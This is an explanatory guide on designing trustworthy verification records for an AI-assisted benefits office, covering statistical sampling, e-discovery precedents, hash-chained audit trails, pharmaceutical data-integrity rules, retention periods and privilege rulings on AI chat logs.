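Factories have used acceptance sampling for decades to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. The standard ISO 2859-1 has tables that give the sample size and the number of defective items allowed. The tables are based on an acceptance quality limit, which is the worst average quality that the buyer regards as satisfactory over a series of batches. For a batch of 10,000 at the usual level of inspection and a limit of 1% defective, the inspector checks 200 items and accepts the batch if no more than five are defective.

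A batch with 3% defective items would pass this test about 44% of the time, so passing does not show that at most 1% of the batch is defective. The tables are designed to accept most batches from a good supplier and to put pressure on a bad one over time. If two out of five or fewer consecutive batches fail, the inspector switches to stricter rules and, for this batch size, allows only three defects. An office that scans forms every month could copy this rule, but it should record which kind of limit it uses, because the "1%" in the 299-form plan is a much stronger claim about a single batch.

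US lawyers sample documents that nobody has reviewed. In civil discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents, and search software often sets most of the collection aside. *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, a 2018 ruling, describes the plaintiffs' proposal to take a random sample of the documents set aside, known as the "null set". According to Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*, the court found the test reasonable and proportional. The side requesting documents would receive any relevant ones in the sample and could use them to ask for more.

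In 2018 the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, issued another order, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, that sets a protocol for how the parties must search for documents and includes a safeguard against bias. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken* explains that the protocol mixes 500 documents that reviewers marked as relevant, 500 they marked as irrelevant and 2,000 that nobody reviewed. An expert then judges all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The benefits office could guard against bias in the same way by hiding the tool's confidence scores and any earlier verdict from the reviewer.

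*Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order in a patent case, shows how misleading a low percentage can be. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents from a null set of about 590,000 and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. Philip Favro, the court-appointed special master, applied this rate to the null set, which had since grown to 662,502 documents, and estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained. Because the estimate rests on only two relevant documents, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 70 to 2,000.

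A new search then turned up 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro thought this cast doubt on the test. But a good random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. The sample had already suggested that hundreds of relevant documents remained, so finding 28 is not surprising. Favro's decision to order a further search still seems right, since it meant reviewing only 50 documents.

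A review can also miss a large share of what matters even when the error rate among the items set aside is low. In an example from Ahmadia and colleagues, a million documents include 100,000 relevant ones, and software sets aside 900,000. Only 5% of the documents set aside are relevant, but those 45,000 documents are 45% of all the relevant ones. Similarly, if an office checks only the forms that its tool flags as doubtful, the unflagged forms may have a low error rate and still contain most of the errors.

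Ahmadia and colleagues recommend writing the plan before the review starts and say that one page may be enough for a simple matter. They also want a record of the raw results, the reviewers' qualifications and any repairs. They suggest that the parties avoid committing to a numerical target in advance, or keep the option of changing it for good cause. This advice suits a benefits office less well than a lawsuit, because the office has no opponent who can object to a convenient change. If the office relaxes its limit after a bad result, the record should contain the old limit, the new one and the reason.

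### A completed sampling record

In the invented example, the first sample of scanned forms fails. The office then checks the forms most likely to be wrong and draws a new sample.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Searching and filing only; anyone deciding a claim must open the scan |
| Population and period | 10,000 paper forms scanned from 1 to 30 September 2026; 8,000 typed, 2,000 handwritten; one version of the tool throughout |
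| Unit | One form |
| List drawn from | Scanner's list, exported on 1 October; 10,000 entries, matching the count of paper forms; fingerprint kept |
| Selection method and seed | Simple random sample, drawn by Tom Reid; seed 48213, chosen by Amina Yusuf on 28 September |
| Size and its reason | 299 forms, no errors allowed; from the formula for a 1% limit and 95% confidence, assuming that the reviewer catches every error |
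| Strata | None in the draw; the sample contained 238 typed and 61 handwritten forms |
| Tolerable error rate | 1% of forms, set by Amina Yusuf on 28 September |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Definition of an error | Wrong or missing name, date or claim number; a form too faint to check also counts |
| Checks on every form | Software compared names and claim numbers with the claims system; staff corrected 12 mismatches before the sample |
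| Reviewer | Helen Marsh, 5 and 6 October, without seeing the tool's confidence scores |
| Results | 3 errors: two misread dates and one form too faint to check, all handwritten; no forms replaced |
| Projection | Best estimate 1.0%, about 100 forms; upper bound 2.6%, about 260 forms |
| Conclusion | Failed; index not released |
| Action | Staff checked all 2,000 handwritten forms against the paper originals from 12 to 23 October and corrected 94 |
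| New sample | 27 to 29 October: 498 forms from all 10,000, with a new seed, 70956, chosen by Amina Yusuf on 26 October; larger because reviewers had caught 30 of 50 seeded errors; no errors found |
| Final conclusion | Passed at 1% with 95% confidence, assuming a 60% catch rate; Amina Yusuf released the index on 30 October |
| Entry for typed forms outside both samples | "Not reviewed; see the sampling record for this batch" |

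## Keeping the record trustworthy over time

A dispute over the benefits claim may start a year after Amina Yusuf approved the award, when nobody in the office remembers it. By then someone could have changed the record, added to it or deleted part of it, so a reader needs a way to tell whether that has happened.

### Late entries

An entry that Helen Marsh types while the payslip is open is better evidence than one she writes months later, after a complaint arrives. By then she will remember less and know which point is in dispute, so she may sincerely remember making a check that she only meant to make. Deloitte's explanation of its faulty citations changed within weeks, and no record from the time showed which version was right.

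The PCAOB therefore limits how long auditors have to put their files in order. Under AS 1215, they must finish their procedures, and supervisors must finish reviewing the file, before the audit report comes out. The auditors then have 14 days to assemble the final file, down from 45. The shorter limit depends on the size of the firm:

- Firms that issued audit reports on more than 100 companies in 2024 have to meet it for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024.
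- All other firms have to meet it for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

The 14 days may be used only for filing, not for further checking. A benefits office has much less to assemble, so it could require a complete record before it sends the decision letter.

Once the 14 days are up, auditors may add to the file but may not delete or discard anything. Each addition must give its date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for it. If Marsh realised a week later that her notes were incomplete, she could write:

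"Added 21 September 2026, 10:15, by Helen Marsh. On 14 September I also compared the claimant's address with the landlord's letter. I forgot to note this. The case system shows that I opened the letter at 14:19."

AS 1215 does not specifically require the last sentence, but that sentence gives an outsider something to check. If Marsh had no such evidence, she should write "from memory". If she did not compare the address until 21 September, she would have to say so, because that would be a new check made after the decision.

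### How to make changes visible

Someone could overwrite an old entry instead of adding a visible late one. An office can detect this with hashes, the digital fingerprints in the benefits record. A hash is a code that software calculates from a text. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code from a text of any practical length. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody has found a practical way to write a different text with the same code.

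The office links its records in three steps:

1. When a record is complete, software calculates its hash.
2. The next record contains that hash, and software includes it when calculating the new record's own hash. Each hash therefore depends on all the records before it.
3. Every evening, the office sends the latest hash to someone who cannot edit the records, such as an outside auditor, who keeps it with the date.

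Suppose record 102 concerns a refusal letter that went out at 15:30, before the approver signed at 16:05. After a complaint, someone changes 16:05 to 15:05 to make it look as if the approval came first. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Hash of | Original records | Record 102 altered | Later records altered to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 101 | 7c1f | 7c1f | 7c1f |
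| Record 102 | e94a | 20b6 | 20b6 |
| Record 103 | 5d38 | 5d38 | b1c7 |
| Record 104, the latest | 8fa2 | 8fa2 | 36ed |
| Auditor's copy of the latest hash | 8fa2 | 8fa2 | 8fa2 |
| Where the mismatch appears | Nowhere | Record 103 still contains e94a | The auditor's copy differs from 36ed |

A person with full access to the system could also update records 103 and 104, which would make the office's own copy look consistent. Someone could then detect the change only by comparing that copy with the auditor's.

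The mismatch shows that the records have changed, but the office needs a backup to recover the original time. The method also cannot detect a change made before the evening's hash goes out. Most importantly, it can prove that a record has not changed but cannot prove that it was true. If the approver had typed 15:05 in the first place, the chain would have preserved the false time.

### Audit trails in medicines regulation

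Medicines manufacturers already have to keep a history of changes to many of their electronic records. The main US rule, 21 CFR Part 11, dates from 1997 and covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration requires. It requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of every entry, change and deletion by a user. Changes must not hide earlier information, and the firm must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself. A signed record must also show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval, so the name "A. Yusuf" alone on the benefits claim would not be enough.

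The EU equivalent is Annex 11 to the guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The current version, from 2011, lets firms decide from a risk assessment whether to build an audit trail into a system. It is stricter than Part 11 in other respects, because firms should document the reason for each change or deletion of relevant data and review the trail regularly.

The European Commission published a draft revision of Annex 11 in July 2025, under which the audit trail should record who changed what, when and why. The draft has 19 pages, compared with five in the current version, according to the consultant Maruccia's blog post *EU GMP Annex 11 Ch.4 & Annex 22*. The European Medicines Agency has not finished the revision and, in *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group*, still lists Annex 11 among the guidance to develop and publish. Makers of veterinary medicines have had binding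 EU rules on computerised systems and data integrity since 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

The Commission also published a draft of a new Annex 22 on AI. Under the draft, a firm that tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision should monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. The firm should also keep records of the reviews, and it may have to review every output. The draft excludes language models from critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. EMA is reconsidering that exclusion, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

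Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* appeared. EMA had received about 1,300 comments and expected a final text by the end of the year. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that the review of those comments is complete.

The Pharmaceutical Online article, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, also gives a good reason to keep old records in a form that software can compare. One of his clients used an AI tool to classify the risk of manufacturing incidents, and its quality team approved each classification. When he and the client compared several months of results, they found that one site had never received a "high" rating. That site did packaging, but the model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, and it gave low scores when it didn't detect familiar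 terms. Some of the incidents should have been rated "high", although each classification had looked plausible to the person who approved it.

### How long to keep a record

The binding periods vary widely, and most of them cover only part of a verification record.

| Material | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Audit files under PCAOB standards | Seven years, usually from the date the auditor lets the company use the report |
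| Automatic logs of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it |
| Audit trails under Part 11 | As long as the record they belong to |
| First drafts of AI-written police reports in California | As long as the police report |

The six months come from Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act, which cover logs under the control of the provider or the organisation using the system. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can set a different period. The logging duty starts in December 2027 for biometric identification and the other uses listed in Annex III. For AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, it starts on 2 August 2028, according to the copy of Article 12 at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

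Even if EU law applied to a UK office, its six-month minimum for keeping logs would be too short for the benefits claim. The model ran on 14 September 2026, so the office could delete the log in March 2027. A claimant who complained in April would find no trace of the lookup that returned the £1,900 limit. The office should therefore copy the log entries it needs into the verification record at the time of the check.

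If no rule sets how long a record must be kept, an office can add the time allowed for challenging the decision to the longest time a challenge is likely to take. Suppose claimants have 13 months to challenge a decision and a case can last another 18. The office would need to keep the record for 31 months after the decision. If it could also reclaim overpayments after the award ended, it should count from the end of the award instead.

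UK and EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than they need it. According to VDE's summary, the draft international logging standard similarly reserves long-term storage for logs that regulation or the law requires. Tom Reid's meeting notes could be deleted once October's planning is over.

### Complete records and personal data

The input part of the benefits record contains a claimant's income, a child's living arrangements and some health information. The record also shows when Marsh opened each file, which is personal data about her. Keeping more of this data makes it easier for an outsider to reconstruct the check, but it also means a leak would expose more. The office has four main ways to reduce the risk.

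| Method | How it works | What a later reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Staff remove personal details from the record | Any chance to check the removed facts |
| Reference to a secured source | The record gives the document's number, page and hash; the document stays in the case system | The evidence, if someone deletes or replaces the document |
| Restricted access | The record stays complete, but few people can open it | Nothing, once they have permission; the office still holds all the data |
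| Scheduled deletion | Software deletes chosen fields on a set date | Everything in those fields after that date |

References work well for the 14 original documents, because the case system already holds them and a second copy would be one more place they could leak from. The office has to keep the documents for as long as it keeps the record, or the references will stop working. A hash would show that someone had replaced the payslip, but the office could not use it to recover the original.

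The extracted text and the unedited output may exist nowhere else, so the record should include both, with restricted access. Redaction is a poor choice for the facts that decided the claim, because a tribunal could not judge the correction if both income figures were blacked out. It works better in copies for people who don't need those details, such as staff studying error rates.

The office could keep the start and end times of Marsh's review and the list of files she opened, and delete the minute-by-minute log earlier. After that, nobody could confirm that the payslip was open when she typed the corrected figure. That seems an acceptable loss if her written reason cites the net pay line.

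Deletion can also break a chain of hashes. Record 102 contains the hash of record 101, so deleting record 102 removes the link that protects record 101. The office can avoid this by keeping the records separate from the chain, so that each link holds only the hash of one record and the hash of the previous link. Software can then delete a record without changing the chain. Before calculating a record's hash, the software should add a long random value to the text, and later delete that value with the record. Otherwise, someone who knew most of a short record could guess a missing figure by calculating the hash for every plausible amount.

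### Disclosure and privilege

Scheduled deletion has to stop for any record that may matter in a lawsuit. US courts generally treat prompts, outputs and chat histories like other electronic records, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). A party must keep the relevant ones once its duty to preserve evidence begins, and may have to hand them over. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case went much further and ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even where users had asked for deletion or privacy laws required it.

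US law has two main protections that let a party withhold some material. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between lawyer and client made to seek or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation. American courts disagree on how far either protects someone's exchanges with an AI system.

The strictest ruling concerns Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a fraud case who used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work on his defence. The government sought about 31 documents containing these exchanges. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that neither protection applied, reasoning that Claude is not a lawyer, that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose conversations to others, and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use Claude. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make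 them privileged. The judge thought Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyers' agent if they had directed Heppner to use it.

Courts in civil cases have been more protective, partly because the federal civil rule covers material that a party prepares without a lawyer. In Warner v. Gilbarco, a Michigan judge refused to let the defendants examine how a plaintiff without a lawyer had used AI. Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* reports that the judge called such programs "tools, not persons". Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery?* describes a similar ruling from Colorado, Morgan v. V2X. The judge there held that giving material to an AI provider does not automatically end work-product protection, which is lost if the material goes to an opponent or becomes substantially more likely to reach one.

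The Colorado judge also barred both sides from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibited training models on the information and, with a narrow exception, sharing it with others. A benefits office could ask its vendor for similar terms. But Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026) warns that such terms alone do not create privilege.

Two rulings on expert witnesses distinguish prompts from AI output. In Villanueva v. Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department, the court ordered an expert with a 40-page ChatGPT history to disclose AI summaries of cases that he had consulted. The September 2026 order protected his prompts and drafts because they revealed his thinking about the case, according to National Law Review's *An Expert’s AI History Is Not an Open Book*. In May, a judge in Connecticut had ordered another expert to disclose the prompts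 she used to select documents, as part of her method. That order is on hold while the court considers an objection, according to Baker Botts' *Are Your Conversations With Claude Discoverable?* (2026).

None of these rulings concerns a verification record. A record of a routine check would probably have little protection from disclosure, because nobody makes it to get legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. Katten expects no protection for business use of AI by people who are not lawyers and do not anticipate litigation. English law leads to much the same result, since litigation privilege covers a document only if it was made mainly for litigation. An organisation that relies on a record to show how carefully it checked should also expect to disclose the prompts. In Concord v. Anthropic (2025), even prompts written by lawyers lost their protection when a party relied on them in its court filings.

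Staff should therefore write each record assuming the claimant will read it, and keep any legal advice in a separate file. Writing less, which some managers may think is safer, would leave the office with less evidence that Marsh had corrected the wrong income, and the unedited output containing that error would probably still come out in a lawsuit.
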